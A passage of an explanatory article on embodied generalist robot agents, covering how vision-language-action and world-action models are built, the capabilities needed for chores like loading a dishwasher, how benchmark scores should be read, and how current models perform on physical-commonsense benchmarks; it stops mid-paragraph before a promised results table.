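# Embodied generalist agents: what they must be able to do in the physical world, and how far current models are from it

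## What is an embodied generalist agent, and how are today's systems built?

An embodied generalist agent is an AI system that perceives and acts through a body and can pursue many kinds of physical goals, including unfamiliar ones. The body can be a single arm on a table, a pair of arms on wheels, a four-legged robot or a humanoid, and much of the research uses simulated versions. The term describes a research aim more than a finished machine. *Unlocking the Power of Large Multimodal Models for Robot Learning* (Ding, 2026) describes that aim as agents that reason about and interact with the physical world "with human-like commonsense".

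At each step, the agent receives an observation, usually one or more camera images and its joint angles, and sometimes a force reading from its fingers. It then outputs an action, a command its body can carry out, such as a small movement of the end-effector (the gripper or hand at the end of an arm) or, at the lowest level, a torque for each motor. The policy is the rule that turns observations into the next action, and today it is usually a trained network. An agent works in a closed loop if it observes the result of each action before choosing the next, and in an open loop if it fixes the whole sequence in advance and executes it without using new observations. Many systems fall between the two because they execute an action chunk, a short sequence of movements, before observing again.

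### The loop as a decision process

Researchers usually describe this loop as a partially observable Markov decision process. "Partially observable" means that the agent does not see everything that matters. The parts are:

- the state sₜ: everything about the world at step t that affects what happens next;
- the observation oₜ: what the sensors pick up of that state;
- the action aₜ;
- the transition P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ): how likely each next state is, given the present state and the action;
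- the goal c: usually an instruction in words, with some test of whether the agent has met it.

Ahn, Brohan and colleagues (2022), in *Do As I Can, Not As I Say*, use the state, action and transition in this form, and express the goal as a reward of 1 for success at the end of an attempt and 0 otherwise. A robot never has the state itself, though. Hong and Ren (2026), in *Unifying Embodied Foundation Models via a Model-to-Policy Formulation*, therefore write the policy in terms of what the robot does have:

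aₜ ~ π( · | o₀, a₀, o₁, a₁, …, oₜ, c)

The policy takes the goal and the whole history of observations and actions, and gives a probability for each possible next action. The robot samples an action from these probabilities, carries it out and receives a new observation. It then adds the action and the observation to the history and repeats the process.

For a robot that has to hand someone a cup of coffee, the state includes where the cup is, how full it is, how slippery its surface is, and where the person's hand is. At first, the camera shows an opaque cup from the side, so the robot can see the cup's position but not the coffee. The robot closes its gripper around the cup and lifts. Whether the cup rises or slips depends on the grip force and on friction, which no camera shows. The next image shows the result, and if the cup slipped, the robot can grip it again. The load on the arm's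 joints during the lift also hints at the cup's weight, and so at how full it is. A good policy keeps using that hint, holding the cup level and moving slowly, even though no later image shows the coffee. The robot also can't see whether the person has a firm hold, but it can wait for a pull on the gripper before opening its fingers. Success is judged only by the final state, in which the cup must be upright in the person's hand with the coffee still in it, so a correct description of how to hand over a cup earns no credit.

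Some tasks require the history in the formula. *RoboDojo* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for robot manipulation, includes a task in which an object disappears along a conveyor belt and the robot must later pick out a matching one. The current image alone doesn't show which object is right. Yet some well-known policies use no earlier images. OpenVLA, an open robot model that Hong and Ren work through as an example, conditions only on the current image and the instruction.

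The loop also makes acting different from answering questions. A model that labels photographs can get one wrong without affecting the next, but a policy's actions affect its later inputs. If the gripper lands a centimetre off, every image from then on shows it in the wrong place, perhaps in a scene unlike anything in the training data. As Hong and Ren point out, fitting a fixed dataset is therefore not enough.

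### What "generalist" adds

A factory arm that passes the same cup from the same spot all day solves this decision process for one goal and barely more than one starting state. A generalist has to cope with new tasks, places, objects and bodies, and improving at one of these does not bring improvement at the others. *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies* (Ye, Ge et al., 2026) gives two examples. A robot model with web knowledge can follow an instruction to move a Coke can to a picture of Taylor Swift, because it has already learned to move objects and only the target is new. The same kind of model fails to untie a shoelace if its robot data contained no such motion.

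The actions a model must output depend on the robot, because robots differ in the number of joints and in what each command does. In *π0*, Black, Brown and colleagues (2024) trained one model on seven robot configurations by giving every robot an action of 18 numbers, the most that any of them needed. They filled the unused places with zeros.

"New" environments also vary in how new they are. *RT-2* (Brohan, Brown and colleagues, 2023) used robot training data from an office kitchen. Its easier "unseen environment" was a kitchen sink, and its harder one was an office desk. These do test generalization, but they differ much less from the training kitchen than a stranger's house would.

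### Four designs

In the oldest design still in use, the large model does not control the motors directly. Instead, a language model or vision-language model (VLM, a model that takes images and text and produces text) chooses from a library of ready-made skills, such as "pick up the sponge". In SayCan, built by Ahn and colleagues at Google, the language model estimates how likely each skill is to be a sensible next step in following the instruction. A separately trained value function estimates how likely the skill is to succeed in the robot's current situation. SayCan multiplies the two numbers and runs the skill with the highest product, repeating the process until the highest-scoring option is "done". When told about a spilled drink, SayCan found a sponge, picked it up and brought it over. A language model alone might have suggested a vacuum cleaner, which the kitchen did not have. This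 design limits the robot to the skills in its library.

A vision-language-action model (VLA) works without the library. It is usually a VLM trained further on recorded robot movements, so that it takes in camera images and an instruction and outputs movements. Brohan and colleagues wrote each movement as eight whole numbers: one to signal the end of the task, three for the shift of the end-effector, three for its rotation and one for the gripper. They divided each continuous quantity into 256 steps so that a model built to produce words could output movements in the same way. Black and colleagues instead attached a smaller network, the "action expert", to the VLM. It starts from random noise and refines it in ten rounds into a smooth sequence of 50 movements.

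A world-action model (WAM) predicts future observations and robot actions together. DreamZero, which Ye and colleagues built at NVIDIA, starts from a video generator instead of a VLM. A single network learns to predict the coming video frames from the past and the instruction, and to predict the actions from those frames. The second task is an inverse problem, because the network must infer which movement would turn one image into another. After each chunk, the system replaces its predicted frames with real camera images so that errors in the predicted video do not accumulate. *From World Models to World Action Models* (2026), a tutorial, also counts less tightly joined systems as WAMs, including those that generate a video first and then derive the actions, those that act on a video model's internal features, and those that predict the future only during training.

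A general-purpose model, one not built only for robots, needs a harness, which is software that gives it observations, tools and commands and carries out its decisions. In *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026), a study of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, the model examines the current images, specifies an action or a short sequence of actions, receives new images after the robot moves, and judges from them whether the step worked. Its weights stay fixed throughout. The model can command gripper positions or joint angles, and the study found that gripper positions work better. The model can also write a program that steers the robot. *Code as Agent Harness* (2026) describes code used this way as the control interface between model and environment. For "move rightwards until you see the apple", the program is a loop that keeps the robot moving until an object detector detects an apple.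 Some harnesses combine designs, with the general-purpose model reviewing the movements a VLA proposes before the robot makes them.

### From SayCan to GPT-6 Astra

SayCan appeared in April 2022, before ChatGPT, and showed that a language model's knowledge of everyday chores could direct a real robot. It also showed that the difficulty lay in carrying out plans. When Ahn and colleagues added skills for handling drawers, the system planned all 21 test requests correctly but completed only a third of them. In September of that year, *Code as Policies* (Liang, Huang and colleagues, 2022), also from Google, addressed the reliance on a fixed library of skills. A planner limited to such a library can move a Coke can a bit to the right only if the library includes a skill for that. In *Code as Policies*, the language model wrote a short program that gripped the can, read its position, added ten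 centimetres and let go. People still had to supply the functions for seeing and gripping that the program used.

RT-2 followed in July 2023 and introduced the name "vision-language-action model" (VLA). Brohan and colleagues reported that training on web data helped the robot handle unfamiliar objects and instructions but taught it no new motions. The largest version sent only one to three commands a second. By October 2024, π0, from the startup Physical Intelligence, could send up to 50. Black and colleagues trained it on more than 10,000 hours of robot data, and after further training it folded laundry from a crumpled pile. At that point, training on robot data seemed to be the way forward, with general-purpose models useful for planning at best.

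That was still a fair reading in the summer of 2026. *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026), published on July 9, reported tests at Anthropic in which several general-purpose models steered a simulated arm directly. The models completed between 0 and 5.5% of the kitchen tasks. On September 3, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Its release statement, *GPT-6 Astra*, focused on computer use, with examples from game development and electrical engineering. *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026) recounts how, the following week, OpenAI employee Thijs Simonian connected the model to a cheap robot arm, gave it brushes and asked for a painting of the Golden Gate Bridge. The fifth attempt was strikingly good. Other people soon posted videos of Astra slicing cucumbers and moving blocks. Unlike earlier language models, Astra itself gave the exact positions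 for the gripper, though it paused for seconds at a time between movements.

Videos like these show that something is possible, but they give little evidence of how often it works, because people are less likely to post failures.

### How to read the scores

The simplest measure is the success rate, the share of attempts that end with the goal met. A simulator can check this directly from the positions of objects. For SayCan, three people watched each attempt, and two of them had to agree that the robot had done the job. Ahn and colleagues also scored the plans separately from the results, which is worth copying. In a mock kitchen, 84% of the plans were right and 74% of the attempts succeeded; in a real kitchen, the figures were 81% and 60%. Plan accuracy fell by only 3 points while success fell by 14, so most of the drop came from execution.

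Many papers report partial credit instead. Black and colleagues give 1.0 for full success and a fraction for partial success, such as the share of dishes and rubbish that ends up in the correct bin. A robot that sorts nine out of ten objects in every attempt scores 0.9 but has a success rate of zero. Ye and colleagues report average task progress, which is also a form of partial credit, so their percentages aren't comparable to success rates. Partial credit is useful when success is rare. Berman and colleagues could see newer models reaching and grasping objects more often, even though nearly all attempts still failed. The number of attempts also matters. The π0 scores are averages over ten attempts per task, so one lucky attempt can raise a score by up to 0.1.

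Results also depend on the step budget, the number of actions an agent may take before an attempt counts as failed. The GPT-6 Astra study reports results at each benchmark's standard budget and at up to ten times that budget. The longer run continues the same attempt without a reset, so anything the robot has knocked over stays knocked over. On RoboDojo, the extra steps roughly tripled the success rate, so a score means little without its budget. Step counts also don't measure real time, because Berman and colleagues paused the simulator while the models computed. Keeping a legged robot upright in real time would take about 83 commands a second, and the models produced fewer than one.

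Simulation is cheaper, faster and more repeatable than testing on real robots, but it cannot fully reproduce contact between objects, motor errors or camera noise. Chen and colleagues use both, with 42 simulated tasks and 18 real ones. For the real tasks, they standardize the lighting and how the scene is reset. The simulated tasks all use one two-armed robot, while the real ones use three kinds of robot, so a gap between the simulated and real scores also reflects the difference in robots.

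The last factor is what the agent had seen before the test. Zero-shot means no training on the task and no examples of it. "Out of the box" can be a weaker claim, as when Black and colleagues use it for a model without task-specific fine-tuning that was tested on tasks from its original training data. Their fine-tuning for a single task used between five and more than a hundred hours of robot data, depending on the task. General-purpose models can also learn in context, which falls between zero-shot use and fine-tuning because the weights stay fixed but the model may be given examples first. In the GPT-6 Astra study, the model turned recorded demonstrations into notes and code to use later, which raised its success on four simulated humanoid tasks from 70.8% to 90.8%. Comparing this result with robot-trained policies is reasonable because they learn from the same demonstrations, but the comparison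 doesn't test performance on unfamiliar tasks.

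## Which capabilities does such an agent need?

A robot needs at least eleven capabilities to move a plate from a table into a dishwasher rack, a chore that takes a person a few seconds. A weakness in any one of them can make the robot fail. In *Coordinated Humanoid Manipulation with Choice Policies*, Qi, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested this chore on a real, human-sized robot. They trained the robot on 100 demonstrations in which a person steered its head, arms and hands, and mounted it on a fixed shelf so that it didn't have to walk or balance. In ten attempts, their best policy picked up the plate ten times, passed it to the other hand nine times and got it into the rack seven times.

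### Seeing the plate and the rack

The agent first has to find the right object, either by matching the instruction to something in view or by looking around until the object comes into view. Otherwise, a robot can carry out a movement perfectly on the wrong object. In one example from *WatchAct* (2026), a benchmark in which robots act on what they have seen a person do, a robot had to return the objects that someone had displaced. Instead, it took an object that nobody had moved and put it in the basket.

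To load a plate into a dishwasher, a robot has to find the rack as well as the plate. In the trials by Qi and colleagues, the head camera couldn't see the dishwasher at the start, and the plate later blocked the wrist camera. When the head didn't turn to follow the active hand, the robot still picked up the plate every time, but successful insertions fell from seven to two.

The robot must also judge distances and clearances, including how far away the plate is, how wide the gap between two prongs of the rack is, and whether the plate will fit at its current angle. Racks leave only about a centimetre for error, according to *Helix Loads the Dishwasher*, the robot company Figure's account of training its own humanoid on the chore. A robot that misjudges the gap hits a prong or sets the plate down across two slots. Colour images alone may not be enough to judge distances accurately. In a second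 task, wiping a whiteboard, Qi and colleagues found that they didn't give an accurate distance to the board, so they supplied depth images too.

The agent has to estimate an object's weight, friction and stiffness from similar objects or from how it responds to touch. Otherwise it may grip a greasy plate as if it were dry, or squeeze a thin glass until it breaks. *ContactBench 1.0* (Xiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests this ability with 3D-printed door handles and power sockets that have springs inside, so two objects can look the same but need different forces.

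### Moving and touching

The agent must predict how a movement will change the scene before making it. In another *WatchAct* example, a robot placed one cup inside another and knocked it over. *A Glimpse of Training VLMs as Foundation Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) describes a model that pulled a hinged microwave door in straight lines instead of an arc, and the door opened only partway. With the plate, the agent has to foresee that lowering it at a slant will push its neighbours aside, and that letting go too early will tip it over.

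The agent also has to make contact in the right place and control the force throughout. A robot hand can't pick up a thin plate from above when it lies flat, so the robot in the humanoid trials slid the plate towards the edge of the table and gripped it there. A force sensor helps when the robot puts the plate in the rack, but the force may be the same when the plate settles into its slot as when its rim jams against a prong. Shan, Hu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Contact Harness* that a rising force can mean intended contact or a collision, and that only knowledge of the task separates the two. They therefore instruct the model to check separately whether contact has occurred, whether it is in the intended place, and whether it is proceeding as expected.

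Adding a touch sensor doesn't guarantee this ability. Xiang and colleagues tested policies on six tasks, with vision alone and with both vision and touch. The vision-only policies struggled to react to contact, and adding touch did not meaningfully improve them. Xiang and colleagues think this is probably because the sensors covered too little of the gripper and the policies had trouble turning touch readings into suitable actions. *SimpleTouch* (2026) reports better results for a policy with touch, including gains of 20 points on wiping a board and 10 points on picking up chips. It also describes policies that used their touch sensors poorly and still misread contact and let objects slip. The two findings are compatible if the main difficulty is using the touch readings.

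An agent must also know how far its arms extend, which way its joints bend, and where it has to stand to reach an object. *Benchmarking Physical Agency* (Zhou, Li and Wang, 2026) introduces WorldLeague, a set of 60 simulated robot tasks. In one test, the general-purpose model GPT-6.1-Sol had a ready-made skill for grasping any object it named. In 30 of its 52 attempted grasps, the object was out of reach. In the kitchen, a robot with this weakness would stretch towards the lower rack instead of stepping closer.

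### Keeping track and keeping up

The agent needs memory because the chore changes the scene in ways the camera doesn't always show. It has to remember which rack it pulled out, which slots it filled and which plates it has finished. *A Glimpse of Training VLMs* describes a model that lost track of its progress. It correctly put a can in a basket early on, but then went back to that finished step. Much later it turned to an irrelevant shoe, and it never lifted the basket. *Vesta* (Bjorck, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested memory on a real two-armed robot that had to find an object in one of four drawer compartments. The attempt ended if the robot opened the same drawer twice.

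The agent must also put steps in the right order. A robot that picks up the plate before opening the dishwasher may have no free hand for the door. In *DROM* (2026), a language model chooses a sequence of motion skills. It chose a wrong sequence in 42 of 250 runs (16.8%), while failed grasps accounted for only 4.4% of runs.

After letting go of an object, the agent has to check whether the result matches the intended state, for example whether a plate stands by itself. An agent that doesn't check may move on or stop with the job undone. In WorldLeague, models declared 279 attempts finished, but only 41 had met the goal.

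Recovery is harder than checking, because the agent must also work out what went wrong and change something. The Toyota Research Institute (TRI, 2019) described a dishwasher-loading robot that could recover when someone closed a drawer it needed open. It put the object down on the counter, pulled the drawer out and tried again. A robot without this ability tends to meet the same obstacle repeatedly. In WorldLeague, when a movement stopped early, the same kind of stop recurred within the next three decisions 57% of the time.

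The agent has to do all this fast enough to finish tasks in the time available and to react when something changes. In a run from *LIBERO-Agent* (2026), a test of general-purpose models on manipulation tasks, the robot tried to grasp a sponge, but the spill was still there when the time budget ran out. A plate that slips at counter height reaches the floor in under half a second, and contact can change within tens of milliseconds, but Shan and colleagues note that a single decision by a large model takes seconds.

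In one system, ordinary control software handles the fast reactions. It divides each movement into small increments and checks the force before each one. If the force exceeds a limit, the software drops any part of the movement that would press harder. With this support, GPT-6 Astra controlled a real arm in 150 trials with 15 types of connector and fully inserted the connector in 136 of them. The software made the contact safe, but a successful insertion took 378 seconds on average, about 90% of which was spent on model inference and observation.

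### How researchers group these capabilities

Developers usually sort such abilities into a few broad groups, which they then use to choose training data and tests. *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026), Tencent's July report on a vision-language model for robots, has three levels:

- State understanding covers what is true of the scene now, as far as it matters for action. For the plate, this includes where it is, which slot is free and where on the rim a gripper could hold it.
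- Action transitions cover which action is possible now, where to apply it and what it will change immediately. Here the agent has to choose a path into the slot and predict whether the plate will touch its neighbours.
- Sequential and adaptive reasoning covers longer stretches of activity: planning, finding the way through a building, tracking progress, noticing failures and repairing the plan. The agent pulls out the rack first, keeps track of the filled slots and tries again if a plate falls over.

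The higher levels depend on the lower ones, since a robot that misjudges which slot is free will choose a bad movement and follow a bad plan. Tencent used the levels to organize its data and its 38 benchmarks, but the model doesn't go through the levels in order. Of the benchmarks, 23 test state understanding, eight action transitions and seven sequential reasoning. Only one of the 38 is about recovery. The model's average score falls from 68.6 on the first level to 64.1 on the second and 57.4 on the third, but the benchmarks differ in difficulty and scoring, so the fall doesn't prove that the higher levels are harder.

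All 38 benchmarks grade the model's answers. The model could tell, for example, that an attempt to cut a carrot had failed because the knife never touched it, but Tencent didn't test whether the model could then cut the carrot. The model acted and observed the results only in navigation tests in simulated buildings.

*PAI-Bench* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2025) divides the problem differently. Some of its questions about real videos concern physical common sense, divided into space, time and the physical world. The rest concern an agent's own activity, divided into predicting the effects of actions and respecting physical constraints.

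*Planning Takes More Than Token Prediction* (Lu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) introduces Causal-Plan-Bench, a benchmark of questions about images and video. Its categories follow the structure of a plan. Executability covers whether an action can start, and effects cover what it changes. Composition covers how steps depend on each other, and robustness covers what to do when a condition fails or the plan is wrong.

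WorldLeague sorts physical tasks by their main difficulty: navigation, grounding (finding the intended object), geometry, physics, memory, or control (recovering from disturbances while following the task's rules).

The table matches these categories to the eleven capabilities. The match is approximate because most categories are broader than a single capability. A dash means that the scheme has no category for the capability, although individual tasks may still require it.

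| Capability | *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* | PAI-Bench | Causal-Plan-Bench | WorldLeague |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find the right object | State understanding | Space, in part | Effects, in part | Grounding |
| Judge distances and clearances | State understanding | Space | Executability | Geometry |
| Estimate what cannot be seen | State understanding, in part | Physical world, in part | Executability, in part | Physics, in part |
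| Foresee effects | Action transitions | Action effects | Effects | Physics |
| Control contact and force | – | – | – | – |
| Know its own reach | State understanding | Physical constraints | Executability | Navigation, geometry |
| Remember changes | Sequential reasoning | Time, in part | Composition | Memory |
| Order the steps | Sequential reasoning | Action effects | Composition | – |
| Check the result | Sequential reasoning | Action effects | Effects | – |
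| Recover from mistakes | Sequential reasoning | – | Robustness | Control |
| Act in time | – | – | – | – |

All four schemes cover spatial relations, whether an action is possible and what the action will change. They agree less about recovery, which PAI-Bench leaves out. PAI-Bench's "time" category covers the order and timing of events in a video, but it doesn't limit how long a model can take to answer.

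None of the four has a category for touch and force or for speed. Three of them rely mainly on questions about images and video, which can test whether a model knows where a hand should touch a plate but not whether it can hold a slippery one. WorldLeague does check physical results, and its simulated world keeps running while the models compute, so being slow can hurt a model's performance. But its general-purpose models control a robot that gets help with grasping and releasing, so they don't have to regulate the robot's grip.

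These gaps matter because many failures occur there. *Cracking Mobile Manipulation* (2026) sorted 53 failed attempts at simulated household tasks by cause. Manipulation accounted for 47 of them, mainly misplaced objects, dropped objects and collisions. Navigation and positioning accounted for five, and planning for one. Bjorck and colleagues organize their model around localization, navigation, embodied reasoning and planning, while a separate model moves the arms. The arm model's mistakes caused most of the failed attempts on the real robot. The mix of causes differs between systems, as the ordering errors in *DROM* show, but a model could score well in every column of the table and still fail because it mishandles objects.

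ContactBench covers some of the missing capabilities. Its eight skills are grasping thin or small objects, grasping several objects at once, grasping from clutter, placing an object where the surroundings constrain it, shifting an object within the hand, controlling contact between a held object and its surroundings, operating objects with joints, and inserting or aligning parts. The plate task requires at least thin-object grasping and constrained placement. Xiang and colleagues treat constrained placement as a separate skill because releasing an object too early or out of alignment can ruin the task even after a perfect approach.

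### The arithmetic of long tasks

Small failure rates add up quickly over a long task. If a task has n steps, each step succeeds independently with probability p, and any failure ruins the task, then the whole task succeeds with probability pⁿ. With 20 steps at 95% each, that is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. At 99% each, it is about 82%.

Now let the agent check its work. It notices a share d of its failures and retries each of those steps once, and the retry works with probability r. The chance of getting through one step becomes:

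p′ = p + (1 − p) · d · r

If the agent notices 80% of its failures and a retry is as reliable as a first try, p′ is 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.988, and the chance of completing all 20 steps is about 79%. Checking and retrying cut the failure rate per step from 5% to 1.2% without any improvement in the robot's movements.

| Case, starting from 95% per step unless stated | Each step | 20 steps |
|---|---|---|
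| No checking | 95% | 36% |
| No checking, 99% per step | 99% | 82% |
| 80% of failures noticed, one retry | 98.8% | 79% |
| 80% noticed, unlimited retries | 99.0% | 81% |
| 95% noticed, one retry | 99.5% | 91% |
| 80% noticed, one retry that works half the time | 97% | 54% |
| 80% noticed, but a quarter of those are irreversible | 97.9% | 65% |

Under these assumptions, unlimited retries add only two points over a single retry, because the agent can't retry failures it doesn't notice. Raising the share of failures it notices from 80% to 95% adds twelve points.

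The formula assumes that a second try is as likely to succeed as the first, but the cause of a failure often remains. A robot that dropped a plate because it misjudged the friction will probably drop it again with the same grip, and the repeated stops in WorldLeague suggest that such repeat failures are common. If retries work only half the time, the 79% falls to 54%, so an agent needs to work out why it failed before it tries again.

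The formula also assumes that the robot can undo its failures. That is true of a plate that has tipped over, but not of one that has shattered. If a quarter of the failures the robot notices are irreversible, success falls to 65%. A check is therefore most valuable just before a risky step, such as opening the fingers over the rack.

The calculation also ignores false alarms and the time that checks take, and it treats failures at different steps as independent. If failures cluster in a few unusually difficult loads, more of the other loads go through without a fault, and pⁿ is too low.

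The humanoid trials are a small example of how success rates multiply across steps. If the counts are running totals from the same ten starts, the robot succeeded at 100% of pickups, 90% of the handovers that followed and 78% of the insertions after that, for an overall success rate of 70%. At that rate, it would load ten plates without a failure about 3% of the time.

The same arithmetic applies to demonstration videos. The Decoder, a technology news site, describes a four-minute video in which a later version of Figure's robot unloads and reloads a dishwasher in 61 consecutive actions without human help. Figure gave no error rates, and one successful video is consistent with quite different rates. A robot that could not recover from errors would complete such a sequence about once in 23 attempts if it succeeded at 95% of its actions, and in slightly more than half of its attempts if it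 succeeded at 99%.

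## What is physical commonsense, and how well do models answer questions about it?

Physical commonsense is everyday knowledge of how objects, materials and bodies behave, such as what will fall, fit, spill, bend or break. A person who sees a full glass near the edge of a table pushes it back without calculating anything. Most people have this knowledge before they start school, and many never learn the equations that describe the same events.

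Textbook physics consists of equations and the skill of applying them to problems that someone has already simplified. An exam question about a ball rolling off a table gives the ball's speed and the table's height, and usually lets the student ignore air resistance. A person who sees a glass sticking out over the edge of a table is given no numbers. They have to notice that the glass's position matters, judge roughly how far it overhangs, and guess what a passing elbow would do. Peng, Lu and colleagues (2026) make a similar distinction in *PhysVista*, a benchmark of questions about videos. They argue that images in exam-style tests serve only as extra cues, while everyday physical understanding depends on observation. A model can therefore do well on physics exams and still misjudge the glass.

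### Where the idea comes from

In 1979, many AI programs worked only in toy worlds, such as a table with a few blocks. That year, the computer scientist Patrick Hayes proposed in *The Naive Physics Manifesto* that researchers write down, in formal logic, much of what ordinary people know about the physical world, including how liquids behave and how one object supports another. On this view, physical commonsense is a set of statements from which a program can derive what will happen.

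Developmental psychologists have found signs of physical expectations in infants too young to talk. In an experiment published in 1985 by Renée Baillargeon, Elizabeth Spelke and Stanley Wasserman, five-month-olds watched a screen swing back like a drawbridge towards a box. They looked longer when the screen seemed to pass through the space where the box stood than when it stopped at the box. The usual interpretation is that the impossible event surprised them.

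Researchers now test video models with the same method, violation of expectation. They show the model matched possible and impossible scenes and measure its prediction error instead of looking time. A larger error on the impossible scene counts as evidence that the model has learned the rule that scene breaks. But the error could come from an unrelated part of the scene, so *Probing Where Surprise Happens* (2026) proposes measuring it only at the place and time of the violation.

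Peter Battaglia, Jessica Hamrick and Joshua Tenenbaum proposed another account in *Simulation as an engine of physical scene understanding* (2013), in which people run rough simulations in their heads. To judge whether a tower of blocks will fall, a person starts from an uncertain impression of where each block is, plays the scene forward several times and goes by how often the tower collapses. A computer model built this way matched people's judgments well, including some of their mistakes. The model also shows how someone could make good physical judgments without using equations or explicit rules.

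### What the questions look like

Most tests of physical question answering use some mix of four kinds of question:

- Is this event possible? *Causal Physics Steering in Video World Models via Concept Activation Vectors* (2026) describes examples from IntPhys, a set of computer-generated videos. In one, an object disappears behind a screen and reappears in a different place. In another, two solid objects pass through each other.
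- What property does this object have? The model may have to say which of two materials is softer, or recognize that a video doesn't reveal how slippery a surface is.
- How large is this quantity? In PhysVista, the model estimates the size of one object relative to another and answers with a fraction such as 1/3.
- What will this action cause? Ferrara (2026), in *DominoBench*, shows a model a drawing in which someone is about to push a ball towards ramps, pendulums and rows of dominoes. The model has to predict which of the people in the drawing the moving objects will hit.

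A model that answers one kind of physical question well may do badly on another. For example, it can correctly say that solid objects don't pass through each other and still be unable to predict whether a particular ball will clear a particular gap.

### From household tips to video

PIQA, which Yonatan Bisk and colleagues introduced in 2020, tests physical commonsense using only text. Each question gives a goal and two ways of reaching it. For example, to apply eyeshadow without a brush, should you use a cotton swab or a toothpick? People answered about 95% of the questions correctly, and the best language models of the time about 77%.

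In *Benchmarking the Generality of Vision-Language-Action Models*, Guruprasad, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) chose PIQA for the commonsense part of a wider test because picking a solution for a goal resembles choosing an action. The resemblance is limited because PIQA supplies the two candidate actions. It also contains no scene to inspect, so a model can do well by having read enough household advice.

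PhysBench, which Wei Chow and colleagues published in 2025, added images and video. Its roughly 10,000 questions cover objects' properties, the relations between objects, whole scenes, and how things move. It became a standard reference for vision-language models, but Peng and colleagues report that models can answer some of its questions without the video because the wording reveals too much. A PhysBench score therefore partly measures how well a model guesses from text.

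### PAI-Bench

PAI-Bench, from December 2025, has 604 video questions about physical commonsense and 610 about embodied reasoning, such as whether a robot has finished its task or what it should do next. Human annotators scored 93.2%, and random guessing would score 37.0%. In Zhou and colleagues' main comparison, Qwen3-VL-235B, an open model from Alibaba, scored highest, at 64.7%. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 61.8% with minimal reasoning and 69.8% with more. The higher GPT-5 score is a little under 60% of the way from guessing to the human score.

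More reasoning did not help every model. The same Qwen model scored 64.4% on the embodied questions with its thinking mode off and 61.0% with it on. Zhou and colleagues suspect that reasoning in words cannot make up for missing a small visual detail at the start, and that GPT-5 gained because its reasoning also involves the images. All these models are about a year old or older, so the scores are a baseline and a poor guide to what current models can do.

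### Causal-Plan-Bench

Lu and colleagues released Causal-Plan-Bench in June 2026 and later added results for GPT-6 Astra. The benchmark has 1,200 questions, mostly about first-person videos of people working. Half are four-option multiple-choice questions about preconditions and effects. The other half require written answers about linking steps and repairing plans, and a language model grades these answers against a rubric. In one example, someone takes the lid off a container and later washes the container. The model being tested has to explain that removing the lid lets the sponge and water reach the inside.

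GPT-6 Astra scored 43.04 out of 100. Causal Planner, a much smaller model that Lu and colleagues trained, scored 45.28, and human experts scored 86.97.

Causal Planner's lead on the test is weak evidence of general ability. Lu and colleagues trained the small model on a million questions made by the same process as the test questions, although they kept the test videos out of the training data. On three outside benchmarks, it averaged 57.35, lower than GPT-6 Astra's 60.75.

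Lu and colleagues warn that the expert score is not a human ceiling. The experts came from the ten-person group that had helped to develop the tasks and vet the questions, so they knew what a good answer looked like. But the multiple-choice half doesn't depend on anyone's idea of a good written answer. On that half, GPT-6 Astra got 43% right, compared with about 86% for the experts and 25% for guessing. The experts' familiarity with the project probably doesn't explain such a large gap between them and the model.

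### TriPhysBench

*TriPhysBench* (Sun, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can obtain the numbers a physical calculation needs. It has 410 questions about 200 videos. In 146 questions, the model has to read one or two missing quantities from the video, such as the speed of a moving hand. Another 182 state what can be observed, but the model has to find a missing property, such as an object's mass. The remaining 82 supply all the observations. The models could search the web and run code.

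Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash came first among six models with 50.38%, ahead of GPT-5.5 with 44.41%. This doesn't mean that Gemini answered half the questions correctly, because the score is an average that includes partial credit. For an answer consisting of a single number with relative error δ, the credit is:

- 1 if δ is at most 0.02;
- exp(−8(δ − 0.02)) if δ is between 0.02 and 0.30;
- 0 if δ is above 0.30.

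An answer that is 10% off therefore scores about 0.53, and one that is 20% off scores about 0.24. A model could score 50% by being roughly 10% off every time, or by being exactly right half the time and far off the other half.

The marks for the written solutions are more informative. On the questions built around video measurements, Gemini averaged 0.90 out of 1 for choosing a suitable formula but only 0.49 for identifying the quantities to put into it. A small open model also used a wrong quantity when asked how fast a falling bicycle wheel would spin. It derived a correct equation relating the spin rate to the height of the fall and the wheel's diameter, but used the diameter of a mountain-bike wheel for a cruiser bicycle and got 15.5 radians per second instead of 20.5.

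The same example shows how close TriPhysBench is to textbook physics. To answer the question, the model must assume that all the energy of the fall turns into spin, which is not what happens when someone drops a wheel. A bicycle mechanic with excellent physical commonsense might not know how to answer it. The result is useful evidence of how well models measure and calculate from video, but a poor summary of their everyday physical understanding.

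### How the newest models do

PhysVista, from October 2026, compares newer models with their predecessors on different kinds of question. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Question | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where things are and how they touch | 79 | 80 | 85 | 81 |
| How large one object is relative to another | 25 | 35 | 43 | 35 |
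| Whether the video settles the question at all | 47 | 57 | 76 | 60 |
| In what order events happened | 52 | 91 | 41 | 83 |
| Which physical mechanism was at work | 69 | 77 | 57 | 78 |
| What will happen next | 48 | 59 | 48 | 47 |
| What would happen under changed conditions | 37 | 50 | 34 | 45 |

Progress has been very uneven. Both newer models are far better than their predecessors at putting events in order, and both have improved at explaining what they see. Claude has also improved at predicting what comes next, but the OpenAI models have not. Prediction questions show only the early part of a video, and the possible endings can differ in fine detail, such as whether an object stops just before a mark or exactly at it.

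GPT-6 Sol did worse than GPT-5.2 on the uncertainty questions. Some of these are about hidden properties such as friction, and the correct answer is that the video doesn't show enough to tell. If a model controlling a robot treats friction as visible, the robot may be less likely to test its grip before lifting.

DominoBench, from November 2026, tests models released in the past few weeks. Ferrara used a physics simulator to build 427 pairs of scenes. The scenes in each pair differ only by a small change in one measurement, such as the width of a pit or of a counterweight, and that change decides whether a particular person gets hit. A model that gives the same answer for both scenes is right about that person exactly half the time. Ferrara tested the models without help and then with hints, the last of which gives the deciding calculation and the numbers for it. The table shows results on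 124 scenes that all these models completed.

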